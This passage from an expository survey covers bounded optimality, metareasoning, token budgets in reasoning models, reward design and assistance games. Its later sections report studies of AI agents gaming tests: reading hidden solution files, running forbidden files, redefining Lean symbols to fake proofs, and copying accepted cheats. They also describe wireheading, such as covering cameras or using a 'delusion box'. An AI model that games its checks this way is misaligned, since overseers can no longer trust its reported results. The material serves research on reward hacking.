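to the score, where P(t) is the probability that the deadline comes by time t. Here the quick reader adds 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525, and the careful one adds 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Their algorithm fills in a table with the best score of any sequence that ends with a given reader at a given time, so it does not have to try every sequence.

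The simulated sorter had 40 neural networks that took between 1 and 40 seconds to run. A network that ran for t seconds had an assumed accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t). The best sequence of networks and the best single network both scored most per second when about six letters arrived each minute. At that rate, the sequence scored about 7% more without any extra hardware. Its advantage grew when the gaps between letters were less regular. A rule of thumb that picked the network expected to finish in time for half the letters did as well as the best single network when letters came very quickly, but fell far behind when the average gap exceeded five seconds. The 7% figure depends on the assumed accuracy curve, and the model treats every letter as equally hard to read.

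A metalevel approach would choose which readers to run for each letter. If choosing took half a second, the quick reader would finish at 1.5 seconds and the careful one at 3.5, and running both would score only 0.46. Even if the machine learned during that half-second exactly when the next letter would arrive, it would score only 0.51. The fixed sequence scores 0.575 because its designer chose the readers beforehand.

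### Programs that only need a faster machine

A program may stop being bounded-optimal after a small change to its machine. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets it if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every level of complexity n above n₀,

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

Here kM is a version of the machine that runs k times faster, and V* is the program's lowest score in any environment of complexity n. The definition requires that l, running on the faster machine, do at least as well as any rival running on the original. Computer scientists ignore constant factors in the same way when they compare the running times of algorithms. Their notion of an optimal algorithm is a special case of this definition.

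Under the looser standard, a single program can handle many kinds of deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of one time unit, then the best for two units, then four, then eight, and so on, keeping the best answer so far. For any deadline t, one of these runs suits a deadline between t and 2t. That run and all the earlier ones together take less than 4t, so a machine four times faster finishes them by time t. In the simulated mail sorter, this universal program on the faster machine had higher accuracy and throughput than the specially designed programs on the original machine, at every arrival rate tested. If no signal announces the deadline, though, someone has to tell the program how good an answer must be before it stops.

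### What a computation is worth

Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to do and when to stop. Doing it for each decision makes more sense when it takes little time compared with the computations it controls. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) summarises Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's 1991 argument that a computation is worth doing if the expected improvement in later decisions justifies the time and other resources it uses. Hüllermeier and colleagues note that this is closely related to the value of information, since a computation, like an observation, may change which action looks best.

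Suppose the mail sorter has no deadline, but each second of reading lowers its score by 0.1. The quick reader alone scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and the careful one alone scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Now let the quick reader also report whether its confidence is high or low. Its confidence is high for about half the letters, and it reads 95% of those correctly, but only 45% of the rest. The careful reader gets 90% of both groups right.

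- If the quick reader is sure, the careful one would not change the machine's choice, so running it has a value of −0.2.
- If the quick reader is unsure, the careful one raises the chance of a correct reading from 0.45 to 0.9, so running it has a value of 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25.

A machine that runs the careful reader only when the quick one has low confidence averages 0.725, which is better than either reader alone. This is consistent with Russell and Subramanian's theorem that a single reader is best when each unit of time lowers the score by a fixed amount. The theorem covers only sequences fixed in advance, whereas this program uses the first result to determine whether to run the second reader.

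A computation may also be valuable for the later computations it makes possible, as *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) notes. Similarly, the second listen in the tiger game was useful only if the agent could keep listening. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) considers a resource-intensive step that gives a learner new hypotheses to choose from. The benefit of this step depends on how many decisions remain, as did the benefit of trying an untested slot machine.

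Unlike an observation, a computation gives an agent only conclusions that already follow from its information. This creates a problem for probability theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes an example from Savage, in which a person has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, they would have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than the prize.

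If the prize is $10, guessing is worth $1 and knowing the digit is worth $10, so a sensible person would pay up to $9 for the computation. The theory cannot explain this figure, because its ideal agent already gives the right digit a probability of 1 and would pay nothing. Savage wondered whether a theory could allow for the time and effort that thinking takes, and suspected such a theory would lead to a paradox. Good suggested replacing uncertainty about the digit with uncertainty about what an accomplice knows, which makes the probabilities consistent but changes what the person is uncertain about.

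### Deciding how long to decide

Metareasoning also takes time, so an agent might have to reason about how much of it to do. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes the resulting regress. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement first has to choose a method for deciding, then a method for choosing that method, and so on. Some theorists extend the hierarchy, often through uncountably many levels, until another level would change nothing. Thorstad objects that solving this hierarchy has little to do with the problem a limited agent faces, because each level is harder to solve than the one before and soon adds little benefit.

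Bounded optimality stops the regress for the agent. A program includes all of its metareasoning, at every level, and the designer compares whole programs by their scores. The mail sorter does not need to justify its sequence before using it, but the designer still has to decide how long to look for a better program.

Good had proposed a different standard, "type II" rationality, in 1971. It maximises expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs", whereas type I ignores them. Russell and Subramanian interpret this as metalevel rationality, because Good seems to be looking for the best deliberation for one decision at a time. They argue that judging an agent this way makes it hard to justify a quick but imperfect method of deliberating, because the method is justified by the time it saves across many other decisions. They add that Good may have had the design of a whole agent in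 mind.

### Settling for good enough

Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality", suggested that agents satisfice. A satisficer sets an aspiration level, considers options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. In Thorstad's example, someone booking a hotel wants a room for under $150, within five miles of a conference, with breakfast and at least three stars, and stops at the first room that qualifies.

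In some problems, satisficing with the right aspiration level is also the optimal policy. Suppose there are many rooms, each equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100, and each look subtracts 2 points. The best aspiration level is then 80. Someone who has found a room worth 80 has a 20% chance that the next one is better, by 10 points on average. The expected gain is therefore 2 points, which equals the points lost by looking. Russell and Subramanian accept that theorists could calculate the best level for certain problems, but they object that such work varied only the level, not the rest of the agent's design. Their universal program also needs an aspiration level when it gets no signal of the deadline.

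The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Simon's approach with a common one in economics, which treats limited agents as maximisers once all their constraints are included. Economists who take that view can say that people behave as if they had solved the problem, without asking how. Simon wanted to know what procedure people used, including how they searched and when they stopped. Bounded optimality keeps the economists' maximisation but applies it to the choice of procedure.

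Satisficing can lead to choices that look irrational. Thorstad's traveller might reject an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, then book a barely acceptable one for nearly $150. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that when deliberation isn't worth the time and effort, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Simon avoided this paradox by calling behaviour procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, which makes the booking rational too. Thorstad objects that actions and the deliberation behind them should be judged separately. Russell and Subramanian's standard is compatible with his view. It evaluates the program, so the traveller's method can meet the standard even if the $150 room was not the better choice.

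### What the designer cannot know

The definition guarantees that a best program exists, but not that anyone can find it. Russell and Subramanian proved bounded optimality only for very simple agents that run readers in sequence. They admitted that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve with a wider choice of programs, and that the framework might prove inadequate. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell suggests starting with very restricted machines and environments.

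A designer may be able to get close to the optimum without finding it. Russell and Subramanian show that if a learning algorithm produces readers within 0.01 of the best available, and estimates their quality to within 0.005, the resulting sequence will probably score within 0.01 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.02 of the optimum. This still requires the right deadline distribution and an algorithm that can learn such readers.

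The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* discusses the principle that "ought implies can", which suggests that an agent's limits restrict what it ought to do. Bounded optimality satisfies this principle for the machine, which can run the best program, but may not satisfy it for the designer, who may be unable to identify that program.

The standard also depends on the designer's probabilities for different environments, much as AIXI depends on the choice of universal computer. If letters in the small example arrived every 2.5 seconds, the careful reader alone would score 0.9, but the supposedly optimal sequence would score 0.7 because its careful reading would never finish. A faster machine could solve this problem, but the designer still wouldn't know which letters to expect.

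### How long a language model should reason

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each token, or fragment of text, takes time and money. *MetaCtrl* (2026) therefore treats overthinking as a failure of metareasoning. On this view, a model should continue only while the expected benefit of more reasoning outweighs the extra time and money.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* that longer reasoning is often uncorrelated with correctness and sometimes reduces it. Such comparisons can mislead if they mix easy and hard problems, because hard ones take longer and produce more failures. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, avoided this by comparing attempts at the same visual puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted longer than their failed ones, while the models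 showed the opposite pattern. People apparently gave up early on some puzzles they were not going to solve. However, each model made only one attempt per puzzle, so the result partly reflects differences between models. It also doesn't show that stopping earlier would have helped.

Simply cutting the token budget is risky. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models with limits from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens and found that accuracy fell substantially under the tighter limits. Models that used fewer tokens when not tightly limited tended to lose less accuracy.

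The problem is harder when several questions share one budget, because tokens spent on one are unavailable for the rest. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions and told them how many points each question was worth. A good strategy would favour questions that offered many points for few tokens, but the models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. The correlation between a question's position and when they tackled it was 0.68, while the correlation between a question's points and the tokens spent on it was only 0.11 even in the longest exams. The five smaller, locally run models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the shortest exams but only 40% in the longest. When the prompt asked for a plan, they spread their effort more evenly but still did not favour the more valuable questions.

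In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sets of six problems with 20% or 80% of the tokens or actions they would normally use. They also ran each model on each problem separately with different budgets, and used those results to calculate the best way to divide the shared budget. This division beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. With the smaller budget, when models missed problems they could have solved under the best division, it was most often because they had used up the budget on other problems. With the larger budget, they more often stopped after partial progress, so overthinking was not their only mistake.

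The best division used results that no model could have known in advance, so the models were bound to fall somewhat short of it. A fairer test gave three models simple scheduling rules to follow. At least one rule beat the model's own choices in six of nine cases, although picking the best rule afterwards favours the rules. No single rule worked best across all subjects. Both studies predate the newest models.

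Researchers have tried to improve these decisions in several ways. *Settle* (2026) cuts off a model's reasoning at successive points, asks for an answer at each, and trains the model to stop once its answer no longer changes. This is close to the value of computation, since more reasoning is worthless if it will not change the answer. The training uses only the model's own answers, however, so it could also teach a model to stop at a stable mistake. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) trains a small model to divide a budget between problems, while MetaCtrl leaves the decision to a separate controller. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) has an agent reason explicitly about what work to do next. At its main budget settings, this improved results in every comparison across four benchmarks and three frontier models. Metareasoning can therefore repay its cost, even though the half-second choice in the mail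 sorter did not. (A later case looks at when language-model agents stop searching for information.)

### Correct behaviour within a budget

Limits on computation also affect what it means for an agent to work correctly. Software engineers usually ask whether a program's output meets its specification, and treat the resources it used as a separate matter. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that this separation may not suit agents that generate their own plans. Such an agent behaves correctly if its decisions are reasonable given the information, time and resources it had.

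Foster distinguishes a budget from a limit. An operating system can enforce a limit by stopping a program that exceeds it, even if the program has no information about the limit. An agent has to reason about a budget, which may include money, risk and human attention as well as computing time. It might use more of it on a valuable goal, or simplify its approach as the budget runs low. The mail sorter does this in a small way, since it always has its best finished reading ready when the signal comes.

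"Reasonable" is too vague to test, and Foster turns to regret bounds and satisficing criteria to make it more precise. Bounded optimality would give an exact comparison, but nobody knows the best program for a large language model's hardware. As a practical substitute, Wang and colleagues compare a model's results when it divides a budget among several problems with its results on the same problems separately. An engineer could use that comparison to find wasted effort, as long as the target accounted for what the agent could not have known when it divided its budget.

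## A vacuum cleaner, a racing boat and the measure of success

All the standards of rationality in the earlier cases take the performance measure as given. If the measure leaves out something important, an agent may improve its score while doing worse at what its designer wanted. Russell and Norvig introduce the choice of a measure with an agent that vacuums a dirty floor. Its designer could score it only on the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift, or also on the electricity it uses and the noise it makes.

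### Two squares and 1,000 steps

Later editions of their textbook shrink the floor to two squares, which makes it easy to see what each measure rewards. The agent perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It can suck up dirt, move to the other square or do nothing. Suppose both squares start dirty, dirt never comes back by itself, and the agent has 1,000 steps.

A simple cleaner sucks when its square is dirty and otherwise moves. It cleans one square on step 1, moves on step 2 and cleans the other on step 3. If the measure gives a point for each clean square at the end of each step, the cleaner earns 1 + 1 + 998 × 2 = 1,998 points over 1,000 steps, which is the most any agent could earn.

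Suppose the designer instead gives a point each time the agent sucks up dirt. The simple cleaner now earns 2 points. An agent that can also dump its dirt back on the floor earns 500 by staying on one square, cleaning and dirtying it repeatedly until time runs out.

| Agent | Points for clean squares | Points for dirt collected | Clean squares, minus 1 per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cleaner | 1,998 | 2 | 1,000 |
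| Cleaner that stops when both squares are clean | 1,998 | 2 | 1,997 |
| Agent that dumps dirt and cleans it up | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Russell and Norvig described this trick in a footnote in 1995 and warned that "you often get what you ask for". The designer wants a clean floor, but it is easier to weigh dirt than to measure cleanliness. The designer imagines that a good cleaner collects dirt, yet an agent can collect a great deal of it without leaving the floor clean. It is therefore safer to measure the state the designer wants than the behaviour the designer expects to produce it.

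The last column includes a penalty for using electricity. The simple cleaner makes 998 moves, all but one of them between squares that are already clean, so its score drops to 1,000. An agent that stops after step 3 scores 1,997. It needs a little memory to do this, because its percepts show only the square it is on.

The agent also needs to know that dirt does not return. If a clean square had a 1% chance of becoming dirty at each step, an agent that stopped moving would eventually leave the other square permanently dirty. The agent would do best to switch squares about every 15 steps, losing one point for each move to avoid losing more on the square it cannot see.

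### When to measure and what to trade

A designer who inspected the floor only after step 1,000 would give the highest score to an agent that did nothing for 997 steps and cleaned both squares in the last three. Averaging cleanliness over time prevents this, but it hides other differences. An agent that always keeps one square clean has the same average as one that keeps both clean half the time and neither clean the other half. Someone who always needs a clean place to sit would prefer the first agent, while someone who has occasional visitors might prefer the second.

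The designer also has to decide how much of one goal to give up for another. If the penalty for each move were more than 998 points, the best policy would leave the second square dirty. Ignoring electricity is also a decision, because it sets the penalty for using it at zero. Some penalties are hard to set. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) cites the difficulty of putting a sensible dollar figure on a scuffed wall or a clean fork that a robot drops.

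### The boat that stayed in the lagoon

A well-known example of a bad measure comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play it by trial and error. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and gives none directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark.

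The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally. If the score is the performance measure, the agent was right to circle, and the researchers' mistake was choosing that measure.

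DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, which rewards steps towards a goal to make the goal easier to learn. Shaping can change which policy is best unless its gains and losses cancel out, as they do with the curiosity bonuses in *BAMDP Shaping*. If the boat gained a point for every metre towards the finish and lost one for every metre back, it would earn nothing by going in a full circle.

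OpenAI suggests having the agent imitate human players, asking people to rate its performance, or letting it infer from many racing games what such games usually reward. The post admits that the last idea could go wrong. An agent that had learned from games with a small penalty for leaving the road might not take the road seriously enough where leaving it was dangerous. (A later case describes an agent that treats its stated goal as evidence of the real one.)

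### When a proxy cannot be hacked

The boat's score was a proxy, a measure that stands in for the one that matters. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when raising a proxy can never lower the true reward. Let J₁(π) be the expected total of the true reward under policy π, and J₂(π) the expected total of the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

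J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that the proxy favours the policy that is really worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans some or all of three rooms, each truly worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy with roughly correct weights can also be hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, counting the rooms cleaned is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, counting rooms ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

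Even the proxy that ignores only the kitchen fails if the robot may act at random. Suppose one robot tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic and does nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen. The first scores 0.5 on the proxy and the second scores 0, even though the second has the higher true score, 1 compared with 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the agent may follow any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The argument is simplest for an agent that can choose a whole policy at random before it starts:

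1. Suppose the two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Take a policy that is best by both and one that is worst by both, and let the agent follow the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Both totals rise steadily with λ.
2. Any other policy π has the same true reward as the mixture at some λ = α, and the same proxy reward as the mixture at some λ = β.
3. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them is better than π by one reward and worse by the other, so the pair is hackable after all.
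4. Therefore α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

The result also holds for agents that choose at random in each state. It still holds if we consider only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or only those that are nearly free of randomness. But if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, and at least two of them behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

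The theorem shows only that hacking is possible. In the vacuum world, the dirt score is hackable even if the agent cannot dump dirt. An agent that waits until the last three steps to clean both squares collects dirt twice, so it gets a higher dirt score than one that immediately cleans a single square and then stops. But the first agent scores only 4 on the clean-square measure, while the second scores 1,000. Optimising the dirt score need not do any harm, though, because the simple cleaner, which cleans both squares without waiting, also gets the top dirt score.

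Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict. It also counts a proxy as hackable if some policy with a low proxy score would do enormous good, such as a dishwashing agent that solves climate change, even if training is very unlikely to find that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a less strict definition that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy with the highest proxy score has a lower true reward than the reference policy. The boat seems to fit this definition, because hitting targets and making progress go together for someone racing normally, but a boat that maximises its score never finishes.

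### Language models and their tests

Developers often train and evaluate language models with automatic tests, and the models sometimes find ways to pass without doing the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, HCAST. The rate was more than 43 times as high on another set, RE-Bench, and on one task there o3 eventually did it in every run. The model could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, which may have made it easier to bypass. The tasks may also have been harder, and METR used different software to run the model.

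*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) planted a folder containing the reference solution and the hidden tests in each of 89 programming tasks, and recorded whenever an agent opened these files. GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of tasks when the prompt gave no warning. A general request not to exploit vulnerabilities reduced this to 15.9%, and a hint about an information leak reduced it to 5.7%. The model never opened the files when the prompt told it not to access solutions or tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 47.7% of tasks without a warning, in 59.8% with the general request, and still in 16.3% when the prompt told it not to read the folder.

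Roth and colleagues consider the general request the most realistic of these conditions, because designers cannot forbid a loophole they have not found. A specific rule can also have its own loophole. When GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, it ran the files, reasoning that this might still be allowed. The rule prohibited an action instead of specifying the result its designers wanted, a solution the agent had worked out itself. Some cases were less clear, as when Claude Opus 5, given no warning, read a test file and matched its solution to it, then told the user what it had done and offered to start again without the file.

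These rates depend on the benchmark, so they do not measure a general tendency to cheat. Roth and colleagues tested four of the models on two other benchmarks. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench, where some tests can be passed only by breaking the specification, but on at most 2% of tasks in EvilGenie. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling results from different benchmarks, but it reports a more controlled comparison between two related models. DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This suggests that training for reward can encourage hacking, though the comparison covers only one pair of models.

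METR found in August 2026 that agents had tried to learn how a cybersecurity evaluation scored them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they tried to make the scorer accept cheats.

Even a strict test can have a gap. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that had to prove theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. One agent discovered it could redefine a theorem's symbols, which made an unproven conjecture trivially true without changing its text. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found them. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

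### How one accepted cheat leads to others

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of spread, with 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem from ImpossibleBench with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

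When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When it was removed for team agents with an empty record, 4 of 68 cheated.

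When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the cheat was accepted. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record gave the cheat no label, and 82% if it marked the cheat as accepted.

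Vaid offers two explanations, and both may be true. Agents may have treated the label as permission, since they often cited it when they explained their reasoning. The record also shows agents how to pass a test that honest code fails, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats. In either case, the agents had a written rule about what they should do and a signal about what would succeed, and they often followed the signal.

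The effect varied by model and problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 Luna agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the results do not show how often such cheating starts in ordinary work. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

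### What a single number can express

Some goals are hard to put into a reward even if nobody tries to exploit it. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives over time, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. Abel and colleagues tested it for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step.

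Such a reward cannot express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The agent may go left forever or up forever, but may not mix the two. The proof uses a smaller task with the same difficulty, which a cleaning robot can illustrate. The robot alternates between two rooms, and in each it can vacuum or mop. Its owner wants it to vacuum one room and mop the other, and doesn't mind which.

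Let v₁ and m₁ be the rewards for vacuuming and mopping room 1, and v₂ and m₂ those for room 2. The two acceptable policies earn v₁ + m₂ and m₁ + v₂ per round, and the two unacceptable ones earn v₁ + v₂ and m₁ + m₂. If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, their combined total would be higher too. But each pair adds up to v₁ + m₁ + v₂ + m₂, so no choice of rewards can rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't help, because it reduces the room 2 rewards by the same factor in both pairs.

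The owner can solve the problem by adding the robot's action in the previous room to the state, so that the reward can depend on whether the current action differs from it. The owner can also use two reward numbers, one for vacuuming and one for mopping, and require some of each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several reward numbers can pick out any set of non-random policies.

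Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable Markov reward for a task or show that none exists. Under nearly every setting they tried in small random environments, at least some randomly chosen tasks were impossible to express. They also prove that a task may be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both. A designer who does not know where the agent will work may therefore be unable to write a reward that works.

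Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories, and prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
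- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1.

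The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. They are enough to guarantee a reward, but it may depend on the agent's whole history. The fifth makes the reward Markov. If t is one step and h is the history that follows it, the value u then satisfies

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount factor that may vary from step to step. The cleaning robot's task violates the fifth axiom. After vacuuming room 1, the owner prefers mopping room 2 to vacuuming it, and after mopping room 1 the preference is reversed. A shared first step can shrink the difference between two futures but cannot reverse it.

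Goals with limits can violate independence. Suppose the owner wants as much cleaning as possible with an average noise of no more than 5. A quiet robot cleans 6 units with a noise of 4, and a loud one cleans 10 with a noise of 8, so the owner chooses the quiet one. If a coin toss decides whether the robot runs at all, the quiet robot averages 3 units of cleaning and the loud one 5. Both are now within the noise limit, so the owner chooses the loud one. No single reward can express this goal. A reward could include a penalty for noise instead of a limit, but that would be a different goal.

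Bowling and colleagues describe an efficient way to construct the reward from preferences that satisfy the axioms, but the designer still has to know those preferences. Their theorem also covers a designer who can observe things that the agent cannot. In that case, the designer calculates the reward and sends it to the agent as a percept, which creates another problem.

### Scoring the floor or the camera

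Suppose two ceiling cameras watch the two-square floor and the agent earns a point each time a camera shows a clean square. The simple cleaner earns 1,998 as before. An agent that uses its first step to cover both lenses with pictures of a clean floor earns 2,000, and the floor stays dirty. The measure was meant to score the floor, but it scores the agent's percepts.

Researchers call this wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of their brains. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau represent it with a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, and the program can replace what the world sends back. They consider four agents modelled on AIXI, the agent built for every computable world.

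The reinforcement learner programs the box to show the maximum reward, 1. Let P be the probability it gives to the box being real, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it does not use the box. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), even if honest work would earn the maximum wherever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

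If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent uses the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box is real. If honest work earns 0.9, the agent uses it by the time it is about 91% sure.

An agent whose goal is defined by its observations uses the box to show itself that it has succeeded. One that earns reward for correct predictions uses it to make its observations predictable. Of the four agents, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because it learns nothing about the world from seeing what it told the box to show. This does not solve the designer's problem, since such an agent would clean a floor only if it could learn something by doing so.

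Ring and Orseau then let the world alter the agent's code. A reinforcement learner with a delusion box can get the maximum reward for as long as its code survives. So under certain conditions, its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. They argue for most of these results informally, without full proofs.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, proposes scoring the state of the world according to the agent's model of it. If the agent covers its cameras, its model includes both the covered cameras and the floor that is still dirty, so covering them is worth 0. Hibbard compares this to his own reason for not becoming addicted to methamphetamine. He predicts that addiction would make him stop caring about his health and his wife, and he judges that future by what he cares about now.

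The repair works only if the agent's model is accurate. Hibbard replies that an inaccurate model would cause simpler failures anyway, such as shooting yourself with a pistol you mistook for a hair dryer. That is true, but the designer also has to identify which part of the model represents a clean floor. If the agent learned its model from camera images, the part that seems to represent a clean floor may actually represent an image of a clean floor, and the agent would again have a reason to cover the lenses.

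Skalse and colleagues treat tampering with the reward as a special case of reward hacking. If the state included the condition of the cameras, a reward could penalise covering them, but the designer would have to anticipate this loophole, as with other loopholes.

A more practical repair is to keep the scorer out of the agent's reach. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer did this when training a model to write code. The developer removed files that might reveal the answer and tested each submission in a separate environment, so that changes the model had made to its own workspace could not directly affect the tests. This prevents some tampering but does not fix gaps in the tests themselves, so a second model examined the submissions that passed, and those it classified as hacks received no reward. But the second model's judgement then becomes part of the measure,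 and a hack it fails to recognise still receives the full reward.

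## A robot that is unsure what its user wants

Designers can close the loopholes they think of, but a fixed performance measure may always contain others. Stuart Russell and his colleagues propose changing the agent instead, so that its performance measure is whatever the person really wants. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* bases this model on three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and it learns about them mainly from what people do.

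The fourth edition of the textbook adopts the same idea. Russell and Norvig keep their definition of a rational agent, but they now call the approach behind it the "standard model" and say it is probably wrong in the long run, because it assumes that someone can give the machine a complete objective. A self-driving car whose only goal was safety would stay in the garage, since every road carries some risk. A chess program that could reason beyond the board might bribe the audience to make noise while its opponent was thinking. In the revised version, the machine pursues our objectives but is unsure exactly what they are. Russell and Norvig admit that almost all the technical material in the book still follows the standard model.

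The formula for expected value can stay the same. If θ stands for the person's preferences, the agent can treat θ as a hidden part of the state, like the tiger's position, and choose the action a that maximises

Σ_θ P(θ | e) · U(a, θ)

Being unsure about θ changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent can learn more about it. A robot that thinks a clean window is equally likely to be worth 2 or 6 to its owner, and has no way to find out which, should act as if it were worth 4. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that this is why AI researchers could usually ignore uncertainty about the reward.

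### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game for a person and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. Both players know the prior over θ, but only the person knows θ itself. Each step goes as follows:

1. Both players see the state of the world, s, and each chooses an action.
2. The person's reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), counts as the score for both of them.
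3. Each sees what the other did, and the world moves to its next state.

In the older method, inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches a person and works out which reward would make their behaviour optimal. If the robot then adopted this reward as its own, it might watch someone make coffee and start getting coffee for itself. In an assistance game, it would get coffee for the person. The older method also assumes that the person acts as efficiently as if the robot were not there, so they would not stop to show it where the spare coffee is.

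Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an office-supplies example to show why people should teach the robot. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

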